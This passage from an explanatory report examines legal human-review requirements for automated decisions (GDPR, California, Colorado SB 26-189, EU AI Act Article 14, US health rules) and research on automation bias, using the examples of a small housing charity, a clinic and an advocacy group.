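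Suppose the caseworker approves 60 rankings in an hour. At a minute each, she can't have considered all the input data, however well she knows housing. If she spent 15 minutes on each file and wrote a short note of her reasons, she would probably meet the standard. She wouldn't need to know how the tool was built, but the charity would need 15 hours of staff time for the same 60 families.

### California: a clear test that few small organizations have to meet

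California's new regulations under its consumer privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the GDPR, they exclude decisions in which a human takes a real part, but they define that part more exactly. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
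- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The requirement to interpret the output is easy to underestimate. A score of 82 might mean that a family has an 82% chance of becoming homeless, that it is in greater need than 82% of applicants, or only that the tool added up 82 points. A caseworker who doesn't know which meaning is correct does not meet the requirement, even if she reads every file. The vendor could fix this with a one-page explanation of the score.

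If a business's reviewers pass the test, these regulations impose no duties on it for that tool, because the tool no longer "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Most small organizations are exempt anyway. The privacy law generally applies only to for-profit businesses, and as Zweifel-Keegan explains, only to those that meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The two-doctor clinic would meet none of them, and the charity and the advocacy group are nonprofits. All three could still use the test as a free checklist.

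### Which decisions Colorado covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on the same day. It has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits, so it is the US law that matters most to the housing charity. It covers "consequential decisions", meaning those that affect a person's access to education, employment, a home to rent or buy, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

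The law covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. The law also excludes tools used solely to summarize, translate or draft material for human review.

The charity's scoring tool ranks people who want to rent a home, so it very likely meets this definition. The answer would be less clear if the charity offered only emergency beds with no lease. The law doesn't cover the advocacy group's ordinary use of its assistant and email agent, but it would cover using the assistant to rank 200 job applicants. The group might then take on a software company's duties in the EU, but not in Colorado, which exempts people who adapt a tool for their own internal use. It would still have to offer human review, but without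 the documents the law requires from vendors, because vendors must provide those only for uses they marketed or agreed to.

### Notices and the right to a review

A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool, and a prominent notice on the application page is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it. The deployer must also explain how to find out more and what rights the person has. These include the right to correct inaccurate personal data, but not scores or predictions. They also include the right to "meaningful human review" of the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The deployer must keep records for three years.

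For the charity, most of the work may come from the letters. If 100 families apply for 10 homes, the other 90 may each be entitled to an explanation, although the charity could argue that a family still on the waiting list hasn't been refused. If 15 of the 90 asked for a review and each review took two hours, the office of six would have 30 hours of work.

### What a Colorado reviewer must know, see and be able to do

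SB 26-189 defines meaningful human review in more detail than the UK Act does. The reviewer must have training for the review and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider relevant, available "primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it. Vendors don't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

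For the caseworker, primary evidence would include the family's form, a doctor's letter or a call to the current landlord, but probably not a summary written by the tool. She is well placed to judge primary evidence, and the director can give her the authority with a one-sentence instruction. The statute doesn't specify how much training is enough.

The information about the tool is harder to get because it has to come from the vendor. A general list of factors, such as income and household size, would not tell her why one family came 84th. Under the first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer fails its disclosure duty if it can't accurately explain the main reasons for the tool's influence. If the final rules keep this, a charity could break the law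 simply by buying a tool that gives no reasons.

In that draft, published in August, the department also described a good reviewer as someone other than the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate, "whenever feasible". The reviewer's knowledge of the subject would match the seriousness of the harm, and upper management could not steer the reviewer or retaliate against them. In a six-person charity, the director is upper management and may also be the only person available to do the second review.

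Two examples in the draft involve a property manager that declines to renew a tenant's lease. In one, the tool counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of, so the reviewer considers the tenant's evidence. A caseworker could do this well. In the other, the tenant has a perfect record, and the reviewer knows the tool well enough to suspect that it has malfunctioned. The next step in the draft is an audit of the tool, or a fresh review of the evidence if the deployer can't fix the tool. A small charity would have to go straight to reviewing the evidence. That might well help the tenant who complained, but the tool would remain faulty for everyone else.

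The draft allowed for small organizations by making the commercial reasonableness of a review depend partly on the deployer's size and capacity, the cost, and the availability of qualified reviewers. But it presumed that a review was reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, which included housing. The charity could therefore rarely refuse a review on the grounds that it was too busy.

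### The rules adopted in November

The department revised the draft in October and adopted a further version on 19 November, so the August details may have changed. Matt Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes the adopted version at length in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Under that version, a rank, score or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, even if the deployer only sees it.

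The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the human who decided. According to Staney, it helps to show that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, had reasonably sufficient time and the authority to do so, and had expertise in the subject. Evidence that the employer sometimes decided against the tool also helps. In one example, a hiring manager who has interviewed every candidate and looked at work samples can probably rebut the presumption by documenting this, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

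None of this evidence requires technical knowledge. Domain knowledge and authority count toward the standard, so it suits small organizations fairly well, provided they keep notes and can find the time it also requires.

Treating a caseworker's disagreement with the tool as evidence of independence is more doubtful, because she might change a few correct rankings just to show that she can. She could show independence more safely by writing down her own view of each family before she opens the score.

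### Objections from business and privacy groups

Business groups argued that the presumption is too broad. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules* (2026), Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to the October version, which applied when the output was "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer would trigger it, so the rule would penalize the use of accurate tools. That criticism of the wording is fair, but people are poor judges of whether a score they have seen influenced them, and the presumption leads only to notices and review rights, not a finding of discrimination.

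Crenshaw also argued that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override, and that the draft's review standard went beyond this. But the statute also sets conditions on primary evidence, deference to the tool and information about it. The Chamber's request for at least 12 months to prepare is more persuasive for small organizations, because the rules arrived six weeks before the law takes effect. Other business groups raised the same problem and possible conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

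The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two consumer groups called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. At least one example in the August draft, about a store credit card, may allow this. The reviewer confirms that the tool worked as designed and that the applicant's credit score was too low, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. That seems to conflict with the statute, which requires reviewers to consider primary evidence.

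### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, deployers generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the department's extra work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee, so enforcement is unlikely to start with a six-person charity.

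A lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in federal court, and the state agreed not to enforce that law or its replacement for the time being. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the order, which bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Read literally, this permanently protects deployers from enforcement over violations in that period, rather than just delaying it. Staney reported on 3 December that the hold was still in place and that the adopted rules were not yet final. Deployers' duties still begin on 1 January unless the court blocks them.

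### What Colorado lost by repealing its 2024 Act

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The older law required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management program and carry out impact assessments. The new law drops all three requirements (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026).

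The 2024 law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the program and the assessments if they used the tool as the vendor intended, didn't train it on their own data, and passed on any impact assessment from the vendor. The housing charity would probably have qualified, but it would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notices and a chance to appeal.

Repeal therefore affected the charity's applicants more than its paperwork. The charity would never have had to write an impact assessment, but its applicants could have seen the vendor's, if there was one. The new law does not exempt small deployers, and it focuses on individual decisions after they go wrong. A reviewer can correct the ranking of a disabled applicant who complains, but she is much less likely to discover that the tool ranks disabled applicants too low in general. Ordinary discrimination law still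 applies, but the new law does not specifically require anyone at the charity to find out.

### Clinics in the US

Colorado's law largely exempts health providers that operate from within the state and are covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA covers most clinics that bill insurers electronically. An exempt clinic must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and extra information if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance. The main rules still apply to its hiring decisions. The law also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and the triage tool may be one of them.

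A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, matters more for patient care. It bars providers that receive federal funds, including through Medicare and Medicaid, from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since 1 May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination.

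The identification step is easy for the two-doctor clinic, since almost any triage tool asks for a patient's age and sex, often for good medical reasons. It is harder to find out whether the tool treats, say, older women with chest pain worse than it should, and neither doctor could learn that from the patients they see in a month. When the federal health department issued the regulation in 2024, it said it may consider a provider's size and resources, and would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. For the clinic, reasonable efforts might mean asking the vendor for results by age and sex and keeping the reply. In October 2025 a federal court struck down other parts of the regulation, concerning gender identity, so a clinic should check the current text before relying on this section.

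State laws more often regulate the clinician's own review. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their license, review all records created with AI to the state medical board's standards, and tell patients they are using it. The required review is close to what a careful doctor does before signing a note, and it requires no knowledge of AI. But it won't reveal what an AI note-taker left out unless the doctor remembers the conversation well enough to notice.

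### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the reviewer must know | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Organizations of any size under EU privacy law | Enough to change the decision competently, after considering all relevant data | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organizations of any size under UK privacy law | Not defined in the Act; ICO guidance expects competence to interpret and reject the recommendation | February 2026 |
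| California privacy regulations | For-profit businesses above a revenue or data threshold | How to interpret and use the output | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers of any size, including nonprofits; most HIPAA-covered providers largely exempt | The tool's intended use, limitations, input categories and main factors; training for the review | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
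| 45 CFR 92.210 | Health providers that receive federal funds | No reviewer named; the provider must try to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar inputs | 1 May 2025 for the duties to identify and reduce risk |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioners in Texas who use AI for diagnostic purposes | Medicine, and the state medical board's standards for records | September 2025 |

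## Which parts of oversight need technical knowledge

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act lists five abilities that the overseers of a high-risk system should have. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, gives them in full. In short, an overseer should be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
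- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state.

The paragraph requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that lets people do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 then requires the deployer to find competent people. Most of the listed tasks need no technical knowledge, but parts of understanding the tool and parts of interpreting its output do, as the housing charity's scoring tool illustrates.

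| Ability | Task at the housing charity | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Apply the limits stated in the instructions | Domain knowledge, time |
| Understand and monitor | Notice one absurd ranking | Domain knowledge |
| Understand and monitor | Find a limit the vendor never stated | Technical knowledge, many cases |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Judge a family's need independently of its score | Time |
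| Interpret | Know what a score of 0.7 means | An explanation from the vendor |
| Interpret | Judge whether 0.70 and 0.68 really differ | Technical knowledge |
| Override | Move a family up the list | Domain knowledge, authority |
| Stop | Return to ranking by hand | Authority, a fallback |

### Stated and unstated limits

Suppose the instructions warn that the tool is unreliable for people who arrived in the country less than two years ago. The caseworker can apply that warning better than an engineer, because she knows which applicants are recent arrivals even when the form doesn't show it. She would also notice if the tool ranked a family living in a car 84th out of 100.

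But suppose the tool gives too little weight to overcrowding and so ranks families staying with relatives about ten places too low. No single ranking would look obviously wrong. To find the error, someone would have to compare many similar families and rule out other explanations for the lower rankings, which is technical work.

The Act's wording obscures this difference. The hardest task on Article 14(4)'s list is part of understanding a system's limitations, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the article is vague about what that understanding means, while it is very concrete about a stop button.

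### Reading a score and checking what went into it

A caseworker should read a score of 0.7 differently depending on whether it is a probability or a rank. If it is the probability that a family will lose its home within six months, she should expect about seven in ten families with that score to lose theirs, and she can compare a family scored in March with one scored in June. If it is a rank among the month's applicants, about 30% of families will score above 0.7 every month, whether few or many are likely to lose their homes.

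As a rough test, she can check what share of families score above 0.7 each month. If it is always about 30%, the score is very likely a rank. If it varies, she has to ask the vendor, since the tool might still be ranking families against some older group.

Small differences between scores are harder to interpret. If one home is free and two families score 0.70 and 0.68, the caseworker needs to know how much a score can vary for trivial reasons, such as how an applicant words an answer. The vendor can measure this variation, but she probably can't. She can still treat close scores as ties and decide from the files, which a statistician might well advise anyway.

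Other mistakes happen before the tool calculates anything. Suppose a payslip shows an income of €1,150 a month and someone has typed €11,500 into the form. The tool may process the wrong figure correctly and put the family last. Anyone who compares the form with the payslip can catch this, provided the screen shows which figures the tool used. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) doesn't mention the system's input. Article 26 partly fills the gap for deployers who control the input data, but a vendor could read Article 14(4) and design a screen that shows only the score. Small organizations would then lose one of the checks they are best equipped to make.

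Interpreting fairness figures takes both arithmetic and judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring tool whose vendor expects it to select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the vendor's threshold, which anyone can check with a calculator. Deciding whether the selection was unfair takes judgment, because interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. An engineer couldn't decide this for the director, who might need a lawyer.

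### Staying alert, overriding and stopping

Staff need no technical knowledge to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a pop-up warning from the vendor is not enough to provide this awareness, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the vendor's measures should make the bias less likely. They also find a mismatch in the Act, which names automation bias only among the vendor's duties. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. For example, a caseworker who has to clear 60 files before lunch will rely on the scores even if she has read many warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that deployers plausibly share the duty for the causes they control.

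It also matters when the caseworker sees the score, because a score can anchor her judgment and lead her to notice mainly the facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing overseers the output only after they have made up their own minds. Writing her note before she opens the score would therefore help her avoid anchoring, and the same note could help the charity show independence under Colorado's rules.

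Overriding a tool requires authority, but formal authority can have no effect in practice. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". For example, the caseworker might move a family up to 5th place, but the tool recalculates the list overnight and returns the family to 84th. She can discover this by checking the list the next morning, though only the vendor can fix it. Paperwork can also weaken her authority, because she may let a wrong ranking stand if she must write a report whenever she disagrees with the tool. Asking her for one line of reasons whether she agrees or disagrees would remove that incentive.

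Stopping the scoring tool is simple if it only produces a list, because staff can close it and rank by hand. If it also sends refusal letters, someone has to know which letters are waiting to go out. The advocacy group's email agent isn't high-risk, but the group's staff also need to be able to stop it. Closing the chat window may not do that, so they should know how to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox. A page of instructions and one rehearsal would probably be enough.

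### The case that oversight duties legitimize bad tools

Some scholars doubt that people can do what such laws require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the assumptions in 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight the policies require. They follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. Explanations of how an algorithm works often fail to help, and some make people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

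Green also thinks the task is badly conceived. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The promise of a human check reassures the public, so a tool that people might otherwise have rejected goes into use. Green argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anyone trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

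The overseer may then take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who is held responsible for a system's behavior despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an ethnographers' organization.

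Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the companies behind the software also blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

If the housing charity's tool ranked disabled applicants too low, the vendor could point out that a caseworker had approved every offer. She would have approved them because each one looked reasonable on its own. The director, who bought the tool and works across the room from her, would find it hard to blame her alone. The charity as a whole would more likely take the blame, and would have to answer to applicants for a fault that perhaps only the vendor could have found.

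This criticism is strongest on unstated limits and automation bias, where good intentions don't help much. It also applies to overriding, because the power to override doesn't help applicants if the caseworker uses it badly. But it hardly affects the ability to stop a tool, and it is weak on wrong inputs. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a caseworker can check an income against a payslip. Green also acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. So "any" is too strong, at least for factual checks by people who have the file in front of them.

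Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A charity could write one page on why it needs the tool and how it knows that a caseworker can catch the tool's mistakes, then show it to the trustees and some tenants before signing the contract. Often the charity won't know whether a caseworker can catch them, and it is cheaper to find that out before signing.

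### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take a more hopeful view. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what to do about a risk.
- **Self-control:** they can pay attention, choose an action and carry it out.
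- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

An overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as she knows enough to achieve her aims. The paper also lists 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, including domain expertise, exhaustion, time pressure and the design of the tool. None of them is knowledge of how AI systems are built, though training could include some of that knowledge.

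One of the 16, role conflict, is almost unavoidable in a small office. The caseworker who is supposed to question the list also has to fill empty homes quickly, which gives her a reason to accept it. A colleague who doesn't have to fill homes could review a few files a month. Better-designed work may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on job design, suggests that overseers who find the work motivating are more likely to have intentions that fit the role.

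This theory depends heavily on what counts as "enough" knowledge. If it means whatever knowledge it takes to reduce the risk, then a person who has it and meets the other three conditions will succeed almost by definition. The charity can use the theory to decide what to look for, but not to determine whether any real caseworker can meet the conditions. According to the paper that presents it, parts of the theory need considerable empirical research.

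The theory is still useful when applied to one task at a time. The caseworker can meet all four conditions for correcting a wrong income or stopping the tool. With enough time and a decent explanation of the score, she can probably meet them for interpreting most outputs and resisting automation bias. She can't meet the knowledge condition for a limit that the vendor never stated, however hard she tries. The theory also implies that she isn't morally responsible for missing that limit, since responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control. This is a good explanation of why it is wrong to make her the crumple zone, the person who takes the blame when the system fails.

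Green therefore agrees with Sterz and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest. Both would expect the caseworker to miss the unstated limit. Green would keep the tool out of use until someone had shown that the oversight worked, while Sterz and colleagues would try to supply the missing conditions. A charity that can't supply them would get much the same practical advice from both.

Such conditions may be hard to enforce legally. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, so a court would probably have to rely on experts, who might look at the time stamps on past decisions. They also warn that vendors have an incentive to make reviewers too suspicious, for example by attaching doubts to the outputs. This would make the vendor look careful, but the unnecessary overrides would harm the charity and its applicants. They suggest that technical standards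 could include a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, which would suit an organization that has no psychologist of its own.

### When the tool acts by itself

Checking outputs works less well for AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every action, she loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she reviews only the general pattern, she may learn of a harm too late. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, and later inspect its logs and revise the rules.

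The advocacy group's policy officer could write such rules without technical knowledge. The rules might forbid sending members' personal details outside the group and require approval for any message to a journalist. She could also read a sample of the sent mail on Fridays. She would find it harder to know whether the agent interprets a rule as she meant it and whether it will follow the rule in an unusual case. Both depend mostly on how the vendor built the agent, and a week without incidents is weak evidence that it will do either.

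### Is domain knowledge enough?

On a more reassuring reading of the Act, a caseworker who knows housing, has read the instructions and can overrule the tool is usually competent. Article 26 requires the "necessary" competence, and Article 14(4) requires vendors to enable the five abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 9(5) supports this reading by requiring vendors to consider how much their customers are likely to know.

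The structure of the Act also supports this. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the vendor has met its other duties, such as those on data, accuracy and risk management. The caseworker is therefore not supposed to make up for a badly built tool, which answers part of Green's objection. But this answer applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover the email agent.

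Of the five abilities, this view is right about overriding and stopping, and largely right about interpreting. It is too optimistic about automation bias, because domain knowledge doesn't make people immune to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that Article 14 requires a real capability, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether someone received training.

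The view fails when a tool has unstated limits. Proportionality can excuse the caseworker from finding those limits, but the families staying with relatives would still be ranked ten places too low. Someone else has to look for them, and the Act mostly relies on the vendor to do so.

Larger organizations don't necessarily have the right person either. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in the UK and Ireland, 12 of them at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Some said compliance teams often lack the technical expertise to assess AI risks, and engineers may not fully understand the legal and ethical requirements. None of the 15 worked in compliance, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so these are a few people's opinions rather than a measurement of skill. Ten of the 15 also described having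 to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and some felt that even a site visit couldn't settle their doubts.

Vendors can have the same trouble. According to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators and companies can learn from applying the Act, turning a vendor's legal duties into tests takes legal, technical and domain expertise, and legal and technical teams often work separately. A large company may employ all the necessary experts but have teams that don't talk to each other. At the six-person charity, the same caseworker may read the instructions, rank the families and take the complaints, so she can quickly connect a complaint to a strange ranking, but she has no engineer to ask about it.

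## How well non-specialists catch wrong outputs

A caseworker who knows housing well and has full authority to overrule her scoring tool can still approve a wrong ranking that she could have caught. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people a task along with AI advice, some of which is deliberately wrong. They count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct advice (under-reliance). Over-reliance gets most of the attention, but under-reliance can do more damage when a tool is usually right.

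### Why a reviewer who catches half the errors can add more

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 30 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the 30 but also overrides 5% of the 970 correct ones. If overriding a wrong output always fixes it and overriding a correct one always makes it wrong, she fixes 15 errors and introduces about 49. With the 15 she missed, about 64 outputs are now wrong, more than twice as many as before. Even if she had caught all 30, the roughly 49 new errors would outnumber the original ones.

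As explained earlier, review helps only if *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), with *e* as the tool's error rate. Dividing both sides by *f* × *e* separates the reviewer from the tool:

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

The left side is her catch rate (*c*) divided by her false override rate (*f*), here 50% / 5% = 10. The right side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one, here 970 / 30, or about 32, so her ratio of 10 is well below what she needs.

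| Tool's error rate | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | Right outputs she can spoil if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 3% | 32 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its results, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. With a tool that errs in 10% of cases, the same reviewer would fix slightly more outputs than she spoiled. In practice, she would probably trust a more accurate tool more, so she would fix a smaller share of its errors and spoil a smaller share of its correct outputs. Nobody can say in advance which share would fall faster.

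### Members of the public using chat assistants

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

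When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group was better than these users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do.

Some of the loss came before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The rest came from people choosing poorly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so people's judgment added less than five percentage points.

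The participants were imagining their symptoms, and a patient in real pain might describe them more fully. The models also date from 2024. Current ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting patients for symptoms they haven't mentioned. But when a model offers several possibilities, a user who can't tell them apart could still choose the wrong one. An organization with a public chatbot therefore has reason not to count its users as overseers.

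Rejecting a wrong answer is also easier than finding the right one. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 Estonian high school students attempted eight math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers and rejected the rest, but they reached the right answer on only about 15% of the puzzles where ChatGPT was wrong. They also rejected 28.5% of the correct answers. Overall they got 43.3% of the puzzles right, while accepting every ChatGPT answer would have given them 50%. The design was slightly harsh, because a student who rejected ChatGPT's answer couldn't return to it.

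People often miss wrong outputs even when they want to be right. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. People who could ask it got 9% of the answers right, against 27% for people without it. Paying people for correct answers raised the score of those with the model only to 16%. Few real tools are wrong that often, so these figures don't show how much harm the advocacy group's assistant would do. But the effect of payment may be similarly weak there, which suggests that telling staff to take more care won't achieve much.

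One field study appears to contradict all this, but its figures don't show how often students caught ChatGPT's errors. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems and concluded that they did not over-rely on it. Students followed incorrect advice in only about 4% of cases, and ignored correct advice and then answered wrongly in 14.6%. But these are shares of all cases, including those where ChatGPT's advice was correct. If ChatGPT was wrong in 5% of the conversations, for example, a figure of 4% would mean that students followed most of its errors.

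### Caseworkers and scoring tools

There is much less evidence about people who do the housing charity's kind of work. The closest experiments concern hiring. *Check the box!*, a study of tools that preselect job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they checked the tool's output. A caseworker who reviews outputs well when there is time may therefore do it poorly before a deadline.

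*Michael is better than Mehmet*, another study of hiring, uses a distinction from earlier research on automation that suits a ranked list well. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The caseworker makes a commission error if she refuses a family because of a wrong low score, and an omission error if she never opens the file of an overcrowded family because the tool ranked it 84th. A count of her overrides would not include the second family, so a charity that checks only the top of the list can't learn much about her catch rate.

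Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested something similar to a tool with an unstated limit. In the last of their three experiments, 243 people classified images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Some received AI advice that was systematically wrong about one type of sample. Those who got this advice without any warning misclassified 35% of the samples of that type, compared with only 4% for people without AI help.

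When the researchers then took the advice away, people who had worked with it still made errors on 24% of such samples, compared with 6% for people who had never seen it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* had reported the same effect in an earlier experiment. This makes ranking by hand a weaker fallback for the charity. If the tool has undervalued overcrowding for a year, the caseworker may have learned to do the same, and switching the tool off won't immediately correct her judgment. A colleague who has never used the tool would be a better choice to rank the first batch.

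The participants were not caseworkers, and they could not talk to families or read their files. Evidence from real offices is more encouraging. Allegheny County staff overrode many of their tool's errors, and they had other information about each family, which people in most laboratory experiments lack.

### Clinicians shown wrong advice

Bauer cites the knee-scan experiment as an example of human oversight failing, but its full results are more encouraging. Clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without, two weeks apart. They averaged 87.2% accuracy without the advice and 96.4% with it.

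The 40 clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with AI help, and 290 of them were wrong. In 132 of the 290 (Bauer's figure of 45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the tool followed its wrong advice. In 833 other cases, a clinician who had been wrong without the tool followed its correct advice. Automation bias therefore accounted for a large share of the errors, but there were few errors overall.

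In the same results, the tool was wrong in about 9% of cases. The clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those cases, and a wrong one in only about 0.7% of the cases where the tool was right. In the formula for review, the ratio of these two rates is about 100, well above the bar of 10. Review by the clinicians cut the tool's errors by more than half.

It helped that the clinicians saw the patient's history as well as the scan, had only one question to answer, and had seen examples of right and wrong advice before the test. The tool's errors came from only about 18 different scans, so the clinicians might have done worse on a different set. Two of the researchers worked for an AI company and several had a patent on the model, although the calculation above is more favorable to the clinicians than to the tool.

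When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterward, none realized that the tool had misled them, and all denied it. German trainees in general practice gave similar answers in interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. One said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it", and only three described a case in which an output had nearly swayed them. A clinic therefore can't find out by asking its doctors whether they over-rely on a tool. A two-doctor clinic also faces the two conditions that, according to the trainees, make unchecked acceptance more likely: the breadth of general practice and the lack of a colleague to consult.

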